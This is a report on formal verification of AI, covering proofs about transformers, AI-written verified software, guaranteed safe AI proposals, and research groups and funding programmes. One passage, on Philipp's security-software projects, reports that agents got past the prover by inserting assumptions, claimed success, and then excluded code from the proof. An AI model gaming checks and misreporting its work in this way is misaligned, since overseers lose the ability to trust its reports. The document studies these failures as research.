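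People have more chances to make this mistake with learned components, because they can choose the test data, the size of the permitted changes and the properties to prove. The taxiing researchers narrowed their image generator's range after seeing the first results, but they had a good reason and published it. A company under pressure could, without bad faith, make a series of similar choices, each reasonable by itself, until the proof succeeds.

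Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and call them "risk cases". Another response is to require engineers to write down defeaters, the reasons they might be wrong. But engineers who believe in their system may choose defeaters that are easy to refute, and there is little experimental evidence on how much the practice helps. Independent reviewers and checklists like the one in UL 4600 probably help more, because the people defending the system don't control them.

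### Process and behaviour

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is also concerned that ARP6983/ED-324 emphasises how companies develop a network more than how the finished network behaves. Two teams could follow the same process and keep equally good records, but one team's network could still overestimate bearing life in cold engines.

The FAA wants requirements and evidence for properties of the deployed network, including its expected error and how much its output changes when its input changes. A robustness proof directly addresses the second property. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford of Collins Aerospace expresses a similar view, saying the company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network.

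The committee's slides describe the standard as based on performance, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. A good argument for keeping the process evidence is that test results mean little without it. Suppose half of the 300 test bearings had accidentally been in the training data. Only 150 would then be valid tests, and the upper limit on the rate of dangerous overestimates would double from 1% to 2%. Good records of the data would reveal the mistake even if the test results did not.

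For the most critical functions, neither kind of evidence is enough yet. The committee's slides present the level C ceiling as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, and the amount of testing required supports that limit. For large aircraft, a failure of level C severity should occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night without a failure could show this in under two weeks. At level B, the usual target is less than once in 10 million hours, and the same test would take more than three years.

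## What can be proved about large language models and the agents built on them?

Regulators have so far considered small networks, each trained for one job and then frozen. A large language model, by contrast, can have billions of parameters, and people use it for almost anything they can put into words. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a text. An agent connects such a model to tools, so that it can run programs, send messages or control a machine. Researchers have proved some properties of small models with the same design, but no one has proved that a language model in everyday use is safe. Researchers have had far more success proving properties of the software that language models write.

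### Why attention loosens the bounds

Language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. Attention layers then let each token draw on the others. To update one token, the layer gives every token j a score s_j, which it gets by multiplying numbers from the two tokens and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the K scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

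weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)).

The layer's output is a weighted average of other numbers, called values, one from each token. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first verification method for transformers. Unlike plain ReLU networks, transformers multiply uncertain quantities together and make every position in the text depend on the others, so the method had to handle both.

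Products are hard to bound because no linear bound fits them well. Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Then qk ≤ q − k + 1. This bound is exact at q = k = 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, while the product is −1. Swapping q and k gives a second bound, qk ≤ k − q + 1, which is exact at q = 1 and k = −1 but gives 3 at q = −1 and k = 1. Using whichever bound is lower at each point would be tighter, but a verifier that carried both through the network would have to handle more and more combinations.

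Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) get round this in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. The lower of two bounds A and B equals A − max(0, A − B), which contains a ReLU. The verifier can therefore replace that ReLU with a line of adjustable slope, as α,β-CROWN does, and tune the slope for each product. They tested the method on ten models with up to six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, allowing changes to one word at a time. With one layer, it did about as well as the earlier method. With six, it could certify changes up to 3.6 times as large, because the slack it removes from each attention layer's bounds would otherwise carry into the next.

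Softmax causes a different kind of slack. Suppose two tokens both have a value of 10, and each score can be anything from 0 to 1. The output is always 10, because the weights add up to 1. But each weight can be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73, so a verifier that doesn't track that the weights add up to 1 puts the output between 5.4 and 14.6.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this part of the problem exactly. Given an interval for each score, the weighted average is lowest when the tokens with the smallest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. The verifier sorts the tokens by value and tries every cut-off between the two groups. For values of 1, 2 and 6, with each e^s between 1 and 3, where s is the token's score, the four cut-offs give 3, 2.2, 2.14 and 3, so the minimum is 2.14. For K tokens, the verifier tries K + 1 cut-offs instead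 of 2^K combinations of high and low scores.

On a small attention model that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, this raised the share of correctly classified images that could be certified from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits and a smaller permitted change, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. In a test on artificial data, the method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more, far short of the thousands of tokens that language models routinely read. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method can do better if it knows only a separate interval for each score. A tighter method would have to use the fact that the scores all depend on the same input and so usually can't reach their limits together.

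### Proofs about text

A photograph can be changed by a tiny amount, for example by brightening it slightly, but a sentence can't. Verifiers therefore work with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model turns sentences, and prove that a property holds for every embedding in a box. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in such a box correspond to real sentences.

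They also built safeNLP, a benchmark in the annual verification competition. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. For each question, the team generated rewordings, used the language model Sentence-BERT to turn them into embeddings, and computed the smallest box containing those embeddings. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark has 1,080 such specifications, with a limit of 20 seconds each.

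Each classifier has 30 inputs, 128 ReLU units and two outputs, or about 4,200 parameters. The verifier doesn't check Sentence-BERT or the chatbot. A company could use a verified classifier to screen questions before they reach a larger model, but the proof wouldn't show that the larger model answers honestly.

A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. When Casadio and colleagues used a language model to reword a question about whether the user was talking to a human, one of the rewordings was a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If that sentence falls inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong. Smaller boxes are easier to verify, but they contain fewer of the new sentences that users will type. Boxes drawn around rewordings were easier to verify and contained more of these new sentences than regions of a fixed size around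 a single sentence.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked the broader question of how often a transformer is right across all its possible inputs. Their model has one attention layer and has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is, but this quickly becomes impossible for longer inputs.

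To find a shorter proof, they first worked out how the model does the task. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so the largest gets most of the weight, and it then copies whatever it attends to. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. They can therefore prove that the model is right on 5, 9, 40, 12 by checking simpler sequences such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12, and many inputs share the same simpler sequences.

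The results below are averages over 151 models trained on this task.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest proof in the table loses so much accuracy because the explanation is incomplete. The proof has to treat whatever the explanation leaves out as noise that does as much damage as possible. In deeper networks this damage can build up very quickly. Suppose an explanation is off by 0.1 at each layer, and each layer can triple any error it receives. The proof can then guarantee only that the error is at most 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two and 328 after eight, even if the real error never exceeds 0.2. Nobody knows a short way to prove that such errors cancel out.

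A failed proof can be a sign that the explanation it relies on is wrong. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the approach to 100 small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The short proof gave a bound of nearly 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% bound didn't work the way the explanation described.

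People had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to remove that step with a crosscoder, a second network that describes a model's internal values at many layers using one shared set of features. The paper shows how, in principle, to turn a crosscoder into a proof. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the resulting bounds were informative for individual layers but useless for the whole model.

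Another approach is to rebuild part of the model until it is easy to verify. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied how a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. He removed or replaced the operations that are hardest to verify, and replaced an attention head with a short program. The part that closes quotations then gave the right answer on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and provably kept doing so when its final internal values changed slightly. Somani says the proof covers only the rebuilt version on those prompts. For a nearly identical task with brackets, he couldn't isolate a small part that worked every time and had to keep all 144 attention heads.

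*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves facts about pretrained transformers, such as which tokens a particular attention head attends to most, that hold for every small change to an input. These proofs can show that an explanation found on one input also holds for nearby inputs, which is useful to researchers but far from a claim about what the model will do.

### Proving the software that a model writes

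Engineers can trust a proof written by a language model without trusting the model, provided a proof assistant has checked the proof. A proof assistant, such as Coq or Lean, contains a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows fixed rules. The model's faulty reasoning and failed attempts don't affect the validity of a proof the kernel accepts. An accepted proof that a program meets its specification for every input therefore holds regardless of who wrote the program.

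In 2026 this approach began to work on very hard problems. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, one lemma (a small theorem) at a time. The agent could build the proof by any method. If the kernel rejected an attempt, the agent received the error and tried again, up to 30 times. A surrounding program blocked shortcuts such as the command that marks an unfinished proof as accepted.

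The main test was Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. A lemma in Iris can take an expert days to prove. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules, and all 217 in a set that establishes the safety of standard Rust libraries. It also proved all 318 in a library where earlier AI systems had proved about one in eight, and 72 that nobody had transferred from the Coq version of Iris to Lean.

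Human proofs of the Iris lemmas were already public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. This doesn't affect whether its proofs are correct, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how the model would do on entirely new software. Experts had also already written the statements to be proved, and writing them can be the hardest part of verifying new software.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software largely from scratch, including encryption routines and the protocols that protect web and messaging traffic. The tool GNATprove broke each claim about the code into small proof obligations, such as "this index never runs past the end of the array", and passed them to automatic solvers. It proved 49,280 obligations in total, about 5,000 of them for one component that a person had written. For three of the projects, Philipp spent about 16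 hours on supervision and 150 euros on the models. He estimates that similar work by hand would have taken 20 to 40 times as much human effort, but the estimate rests on a single comparison.

The number of obligations makes the result sound stronger than it is. GNATprove showed that a few components, such as the hash functions, compute exactly what they should. For the communication protocols and the newer encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, it mostly showed only that the code has no runtime errors such as overflow or reading outside an array, so the code could still compute the wrong thing.

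GNATprove also relies on its solvers, which normally give no evidence when they report that no counterexample exists. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), agents built checkers for such answers, similar to the proof checkers for neural network verifiers described earlier. Each checker has a machine-checked proof of soundness. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 Rust packages, and accepted 15,662 proofs from another type of logic solver. The project also found faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including the widely used z3, that could make them accept false claims.

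### When the proof is right and the software is wrong

Two faults in Philipp's security software remained after every proof had passed. One was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. No proof obligation specified what the encoder should produce, so GNATprove could not detect the mistake. Only tests against standard values for the larger sizes revealed it.

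The other was in SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. The agent swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. When Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, the standard implementation, the opening exchange worked because it doesn't use those keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Testing the program only against another copy of itself would have missed the error, because both sides would have made the same mistake.

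The agents also bypassed the check. When one couldn't prove some obligations, it inserted commands telling GNATprove to assume they were true, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, agents excluded many pieces of code from the proof. He couldn't ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

His second project therefore stops agents from editing a specification after review. This keeps them from weakening it, but it may still be wrong. By deliberately planting faults, Philipp found a gap in the specification for an early version of one checker. Swapping two commands made the program print "verified" every time it rejected a proof, and the altered program still passed verification.

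Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that checking specifications is now the main bottleneck, because only the user knows what the program is meant to do. He gives the example of a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but it required only that every element of the result appear in both lists, with no repeats, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

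Concrete examples can help users judge AI-written code. A tool called TiCoder looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. For a protocol like SSH, the user may not know which output is right.

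If an agent writes a program and engineers verify it before use, the finished product needn't contain a learned component, and ordinary software assurance applies. This approach doesn't help with an agent that decides what to do while running, such as one that answers email or manages a factory.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal for getting proofs about systems like these. It has three parts:

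- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

The first two correspond to the environment model and the property to check, which Seshia and colleagues listed in 2016 among the things a verifier needs. Seshia co-wrote both papers. The proposal is much more ambitious, though, because it is meant to cover very capable AI systems and the harm they could do in the world at large.

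Suppose an AI proposes a schedule for the power stations on an electricity grid. The world model would describe the power lines, the stations and the possible range of demand, and the specification would limit the load on each line. The verifier would then check the schedule before anyone used it. Only the schedule has to pass, so there is no need to verify the AI's billions of parameters.

The most serious objection is that the world model can't be made accurate enough. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model people or living things in enough detail, or measure their starting state well enough, to prove much about real threats. Drug companies run clinical trials because no model reliably predicts what a new molecule will do in a patient. An agent that sends persuasive messages would need a model of how each reader will react.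 The guarantee also can't be stronger than people's confidence in the model. If a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the proof supports an overall limit of only about 1%.

Proponents reply that a model doesn't have to predict everything. It can cautiously allow for every outcome that might be possible, as engineers do when they assume the strongest plausible gust of wind, or it can cover a single, well-understood application. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, defended it along these lines in 2025, adding that AI systems could help to write the models and that a monitor could switch to a safe backup if the predictions stopped matching the world.

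I think this reply works for the electricity grid but not for the persuasive messages. Grid engineers already have good models, and a cautious model still permits plenty of useful schedules. A model that allows for every possible human reaction would be accurate, but almost no message could be proved harmless under it. The verifier that always reports a crash because another car might swerve has the same problem.

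Critics also object that nobody can write down what counts as harm. Proponents answer that a specification needn't capture all human values, because it can rule out particular disasters or use a cautious substitute, such as allowing a laboratory to make only molecules on an approved list. That seems right for some dangers, but safety then depends entirely on the list, and somebody has to decide what goes on it. The faults in Philipp's case occurred even though public standards set out exactly what the software should do, and no such standard exists for "don't cause serious harm". His agents also exploited weaknesses in the checks they were given, and a more capable AI might find weaknesses that reviewers had missed.

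Max Tegmark of MIT would avoid deploying the most powerful networks at all. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes using them to discover new methods and then having the AI turn those methods into ordinary verified programs. He reports that when people supplied only the specification, AI systems produced both a program and a valid proof in 27% of cases in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. I expect these rates to rise a lot, given how quickly agents have improved at writing proofs.

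Tegmark's example, an algorithm that flies a rocket to a space station, suits the idea well because engineers can define a successful docking. Pedestrian recognition is a poor fit because nobody can write the specification. He conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to express more of what they know as code, but that wouldn't supply the missing specification.

### Verifying only what surrounds the model

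Zheng and colleagues propose a narrower approach for vehicles and robots that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They would leave the model unverified and never let it control the machine directly. The model would help build an explicit description of the objects in the scene, their positions and their relationships, and conventional software would plan from that description. Engineers could then verify the planner, the constraints on its actions and the interface through which the model supplies information.

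The interface needs a precise contract. Along with the label "pedestrian", the model would have to report a position, an estimate of its uncertainty, how long the report stays valid and the conditions in which it is reliable. If those conditions don't hold, it must report "unknown". Suppose the model reports a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, plus or minus 2 metres. Engineers could prove that the planner always uses 38 metres and stops in time, regardless of how the model works internally. A Simplex switch, like those described earlier, would take over if a monitor detected a violation.

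This approach is much more realistic than a guarantee about the whole world, because the parts to be proved are ordinary software with ordinary specifications. But it is still a research agenda, and there is no complete system to test. The contract records what the model is supposed to do, and Zheng and colleagues say that this doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. The proofs don't help if the model misses a pedestrian, so testing is needed to measure how often that happens.

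The same arrangement would suit agents that work only with software. A company could let an agent propose payments and have a small verified program reject any that exceed 500 euros or go to an account that isn't on an approved list. The proof would hold even if someone tricked the agent with a malicious email, provided the agent had no other way to move money and couldn't edit the list. But the program wouldn't stop the agent from paying an approved supplier 400 euros for goods that never arrived.

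## Which universities and institutes work on this, and on what?

Most research groups specialise in one method, and some methods attract far more groups than others. In 2026, teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP, where verifiers analyse networks in isolation, but only four in the ARCH competition for networks that control machines. Public funders have also steered the work, most recently when a £59 million British programme switched its focus from physical systems to security software.

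### Verifying networks

Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois is probably the most influential in neural network verification. It develops α,β-CROWN with partners at UCLA, Drexel, Duke and RWTH Aachen, and has extended the verifier from ReLU networks to many other functions. Several competing verifiers build on the same research. According to Ladner and colleagues, RWTH Aachen's SuperSimple uses the Illinois group's software library to compute bounds, while Stony Brook's Vibecheck and the University of Kent's Bright use similar bounding methods. Sharing code and methods saves time but can also spread mistakes, so agreement between these verifiers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tools.

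Other groups work on narrower questions. Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook has tested how well an AI agent can write a verifier, and has reduced the memory that its older tool, nnenum, needs for image networks. George Mason University designs NeuralSAT to run on very different networks without tuning. Konstantin Kaulen at RWTH Aachen studies how much a non-expert can prove with simple methods and a modest computer. CEA-List in France has extended PyRAT to properties that relate several inputs or several networks, such as monotonicity.

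A few groups study whether a verifier's answers can be trusted. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, compares the limits it computes with the values from real runs of the network. If it computes an upper limit of 2 for some unit and a run gives 2.3, the verifier has a bug. Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Stanford develop Marabou, the verifier that writes proofs for a separate checker. Murray, whose certifier allows for rounding, works at the University of Melbourne.

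### Proving that controllers are safe

CORA, from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, was the only tool entered in both 2026 competitions. The group also trains networks to be easier to verify. Georgia Tech's immrax and JuliaReach, which researchers at Aalborg University help to develop, were entered only in the closed-loop competition. At Stanford, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett work on closed-loop verification for controllers that use camera images as input.

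Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University helps run both competitions and maintains NNV. NNV requires MATLAB, which most machine-learning researchers don't work in, so in 2026 the group entered a Python successor, n2v, in VNN-COMP. The latest version of NNV can also analyse what happens when a network's weights change slightly, for example because of a hardware fault.

*Safeguarded AI*, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds several British groups that study systems with random behaviour. Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford works on formal certification of AI agents, and Radu Calinescu at York is building a general framework for modelling and verifying random systems. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham works on supermartingale certificates, the counterpart of barrier functions for random systems.

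A supermartingale certificate assigns each state a nonnegative number that never rises on average from one step to the next. Suppose the number is 0.01 at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state. A 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state would make the average at least 0.05, which is impossible because the average can't rise above 0.01. The chance of reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most 1%, however long the system runs.

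### Protecting and testing whole systems

Many of the groups working on runtime safeguards are at American universities that won grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. Princeton's project is a supervisor that monitors a robot continuously and intervenes when necessary. Illinois and the University of South Carolina are developing a version of the Simplex architecture that can adapt to unexpected changes. Pennsylvania and Berkeley study the trade-off between the data a learning robot gains by exploring its surroundings and the danger it faces in doing so. The University of Virginia generates rare but realistic traffic scenarios to find ones in which self-driving software fails, then uses those to improve the software. In Austria, Pranger and Könighofer of Graz University of Technology maintain the shielding tool described earlier.

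Groups in Australia and Japan are prominent in work on systems that contain large AI models. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports on a seminar that brought several of them together. Xi Zheng's group at Macquarie University in Sydney uses language models to extract requirements from traffic rules and accident reports and turn them into test scenarios for cars and drones. It has also built a system that checks whether a drone's landing site is safe by applying explicit rules to a neural network's description of the site. A language model drafts the rules and people review them.

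Lei Ma, of the universities of Tokyo and Alberta, presented LUNA, which sorts a language model's internal values into a limited number of states and estimates how likely the model is to move from one state to another. This gives a Markov chain, like the one in the TaxiNet analysis, but for text. An unusual path through the states can signal a problem with the answer, though this warning is statistical because the chain only approximates the model.

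Fewer groups concentrate on assurance cases and certification. York developed AMLAS, and Colin Paterson, who co-wrote it, took part with researchers from Manchester and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA in the workshop that led to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*. Mitra Nasri of Eindhoven University of Technology works on using existing functional safety standards to certify cars that contain AI.

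None of the VNN-COMP teams or the seminar's 23 listed participants came from an institution in China or Singapore. Entering the contest is voluntary and the seminar was small, so both are poor measures of how much research a country does.

### DARPA: two attempts at assurance

In 2017 DARPA, the US defence research agency, started Assured Autonomy, one of the first large programmes on this subject. It aimed to make systems that learn, such as driverless vehicles and drones, more predictable (DARPA, 2017). SRI, a non-profit research institute in California, received $2.02 million for its part. SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy* describes the programme's central idea, continual assurance, in which engineers would establish safety provisionally during design, then keep checking and updating the evidence while the system operated.

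According to ExecutiveBiz, the first phase ended with demonstrations on real machines. Researchers tried their tools on a Boeing test aircraft and simulator. HRL Laboratories and the US Army used an autonomous military vehicle, and Northrop Grumman worked with Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt on an underwater vehicle that monitors its own condition. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, called this significant progress but said important work remained before the technology could be used in the real world. DARPA was still sponsoring the programme in May 2022.

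The programme's most lasting effect on research may be its test cases. It produced TaxiNet, the Boeing taxiing network, which several teams have analysed. Its pipe-following underwater vehicle became a case study at the *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* workshop. Shared examples like these save each group from having to invent its own system and make results easier to compare.

A second programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), tries to change the learned component itself. The reasons given in DARPA's *ANSR* are that retraining a faulty network may not remove the fault, and that a network that often triggers its safety backup may never finish its mission. For example, a drone that turns back whenever its camera network is unsure would be safe but useless. ANSR therefore combines learning with explicit reasoning about background knowledge, such as what causes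 what.

DARPA asked for proposals for its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme in June 2022 (DARPA, 2022) and chose four teams the following year. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), programme manager Alvaro Velasquez describes trust as confidence in a system's "ability to perform an underspecified task". This is harder than the usual goal of formal verification, because a verifier needs a complete specification before it can start. The programme has three phases. SRI's share is $5.4 million, according to its *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*.

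### The National Science Foundation: evidence beyond proof

The civilian programme, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), paid for smaller university projects. It offered $20 million over two years, with grants of up to $800,000 for three years or $1.5 million for four. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, contributed $5 million. Applicants had to state in plain English what "safe" meant for the whole system and list their assumptions about its surroundings. Larger projects also had to include experiments on a real learning-enabled system.

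In its call for proposals, NSF warned that guaranteeing safety for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible", and that researchers will often have to rely on systematically generated test data instead. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, although much of the work on local robustness began with deliberately altered images. In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Only two of the project summaries mention verification, and most of the others concern monitoring, stress tests or safer ways to train a system by trial and error.

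NSF has archived the call, whose last deadline was in January 2024. The three-year grants from the first round should be ending about now, and the four-year ones in 2027.

NSF and DARPA have started a joint programme, AI Forge, that connects universities, AI companies and government agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists its themes as interpretability, AI control (keeping a model from causing harm even if it tries to) and robustness against attack. Formal verification could contribute to all three but isn't itself a theme. In August 2026, AI Forge listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

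### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has changed more than the American programmes have. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and clinical trials, with a verified "gatekeeper" checking its decisions. ARIA hoped that successful examples would persuade governments and companies to allow powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

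In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for a team that would have developed AI models for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected, which meant that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would probably appear anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant. The money went to software tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs.

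ARIA later dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects could continue. One of these, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that applications will now focus on cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser.

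In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann also gives a political reason for the change. An international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so ARIA decided to help society withstand AI-enabled attacks instead. She cites DARPA's earlier HACMS programme, in which formally verified software held up against expert attackers on real machines, including a helicopter. The proofs took a lot of human effort, which she expects AI agents to reduce.

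Under the current call, teams work in eight-week cycles, using AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team then attacks each system. ARIA reviews applications every quarter, and the whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The new plan fits the evidence that AI-written proofs have improved very quickly, but it moves money away from learned components in physical systems, where proof is still weakest. Even among the 22 theory projects ARIA funds, only two have titles that mention neural networks or machine learning. Ammann still wants the programme to work on neural controllers for power grids and transport later, but it has little more than a year left.

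### What researchers agreed on at Shonan

Zheng, Baruah and Thompson describe a seminar held at the Shonan Village Center in Japan from 9 to 12 March 2026. It covered using large AI models to build, test and verify physical systems, and verifying the models themselves. Fourteen of the participants then wrote the October 2026 research agenda that proposes verifying only what surrounds the model.

The participants broadly agreed that specifications are a bigger obstacle than the verifiers. "Avoid collisions", for example, is far too weak a requirement for a self-driving car, because a car that never moves would meet it. They also doubted the value of many existing guarantees because, according to the seminar report by Zheng and colleagues, proofs about a component's robustness often don't match the properties of the whole system that engineers care about. Tevfik Bultan of the University of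 California, Santa Barbara, reported that more accurate or robust medical image classifiers were not always less risky, since a classifier that makes few mistakes can still make the ones that harm patients most.

The participants also agreed on near-term targets to start with. These include translating code from one language to another with a proof that its behaviour stays the same, and verifying guardrail models, the small classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of a larger model. Both have fairly clear tests of success. The participants wanted AI models to suggest specifications and proofs, but only if an independent program checks the result.

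In the October agenda, Zheng and colleagues put these points in order. Researchers would first work on tasks with a clear test of correctness, then on combining the evidence for a whole system, and then on keeping that evidence valid while the system operates. They would try to verify large models directly only after that, and systems could be trustworthy without this last step.

### Where priorities differ

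Taylor Johnson signed the October agenda, but at Shonan he also argued for the more direct challenge of verifying a realistic language model. He suggested starting with small open models such as SmolLM2-135M, which has 135 million parameters, because verifiers can already analyse networks with about 100 million. This comparison is probably too optimistic, because the network of that size in VNN-COMP is an image classifier. SmolLM2 is about 1,800 times as large as the competition's bigger transformer, which was itself hard to verify. The challenge could be useful even if nobody meets it soon, because it would push researchers to work out what to prove about text.

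Researchers also disagree about what kind of guarantee to aim for. Lei Ma argued that large models need statistical guarantees, whereas conventional verification gives either a proof or a counterexample. NSF's programme accepted both kinds of evidence. ARIA's cybersecurity call requires machine-checked proofs. This requirement is reasonable for conventional software but would rule out most learned components.

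Dalrymple and the Shonan participants also differ on training AI models with feedback from verifiers. Dalrymple expects AI companies to want ARIA's tools for this, because a model can't easily cheat a proof checker, whereas it can write a program that passes the tests and is still wrong. The Shonan participants were more cautious because a checker usually returns only yes or no, so a model that keeps failing gets very little information about how to improve. Both points can be true. Rewarding partial progress, such as proving some of the steps, would give the model more to learn from, but researchers would have to make sure that it couldn't earn the reward without getting closer to a proof.

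The funders and researchers also put different weight on backups. The October agenda relies on a Simplex switch to keep the system safe when the learned component fails, while DARPA started ANSR partly because a backup that takes over too often defeats the purpose of the system. Even when a backup keeps the system safe, making the system more useful requires a better learned component.

### Problems that attract few groups

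Text is the clearest gap in network verification. Only one of the 24 benchmarks in VNN-COMP's regular track concerns text, while at least ten concern images. To close this gap, the Shonan participants want precise definitions of when two sentences mean the same thing and what counts as a correct answer. They want to start with code and mathematics, where both are easier to define.

Few researchers study how to combine different kinds of evidence, although almost every real system would need this. Suppose engineers prove that a car is safe whenever its camera network is wrong by less than 2 metres, and tests show with 95% confidence that larger errors occur in fewer than one image in 1,000. At ten images a second, that could still mean one larger error every 100 seconds on average. The overall risk also depends on whether these errors come singly or in long runs and on what the car is doing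 at the time, which neither the proof nor the error rate covers. In the October agenda, Zheng and colleagues warn against merging such results into a single confidence score, but they leave open how to combine them.

Updates raise a similar problem. A company that replaces a car's camera network would like to keep all its evidence about the rest of the car. The October agenda suggests it could do so if the new network meets the same written contract as the old one. But each update would still need a large new set of labelled images to test whether the new network meets the contract.

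People discuss specifications much more than they research them. One part of ARIA's programme addresses them with tools that help people write requirements, find hidden assumptions and review what an AI agent has written. These tools may work well for software but would help less with a pedestrian detector.

The table lists the main groups by direction.

| Direction | Groups | Recent focus | Tool or programme |
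|---|---|---|---|
| Faster network verification | Illinois, Stony Brook, George Mason, RWTH Aachen, CEA-List, Kent | More types of network, less tuning, AI-written verifiers | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, SuperSimple, PyRAT, Bright |
| Trustworthy verifiers | Hebrew University, Stanford, Melbourne, New South Wales | Checkable proofs, rounding, bugs in verifiers | Marabou, ACT |
| Closed-loop proof | TU Munich, Vanderbilt, Georgia Tech, Aalborg, Stanford | Longer runs, controllers with cameras | CORA, NNV and n2v, immrax, JuliaReach |
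| Random systems | Oxford, Birmingham, York | Certificates that limit the chance of failure | ARIA Safeguarded AI |
| Runtime protection | Princeton, Illinois, Pennsylvania, Berkeley, Graz | Supervisors, Simplex, shields | NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US groups) |
| Systems with large AI models | Macquarie, Tokyo, Vanderbilt | Explicit rules, test scenarios, small language models | LUNA, October 2026 agenda |
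| Assurance and certification | York, Manchester, Eindhoven, SRI | Safety arguments, standards for cars and robots | AMLAS, DARPA Assured Autonomy and ANSR (SRI) |
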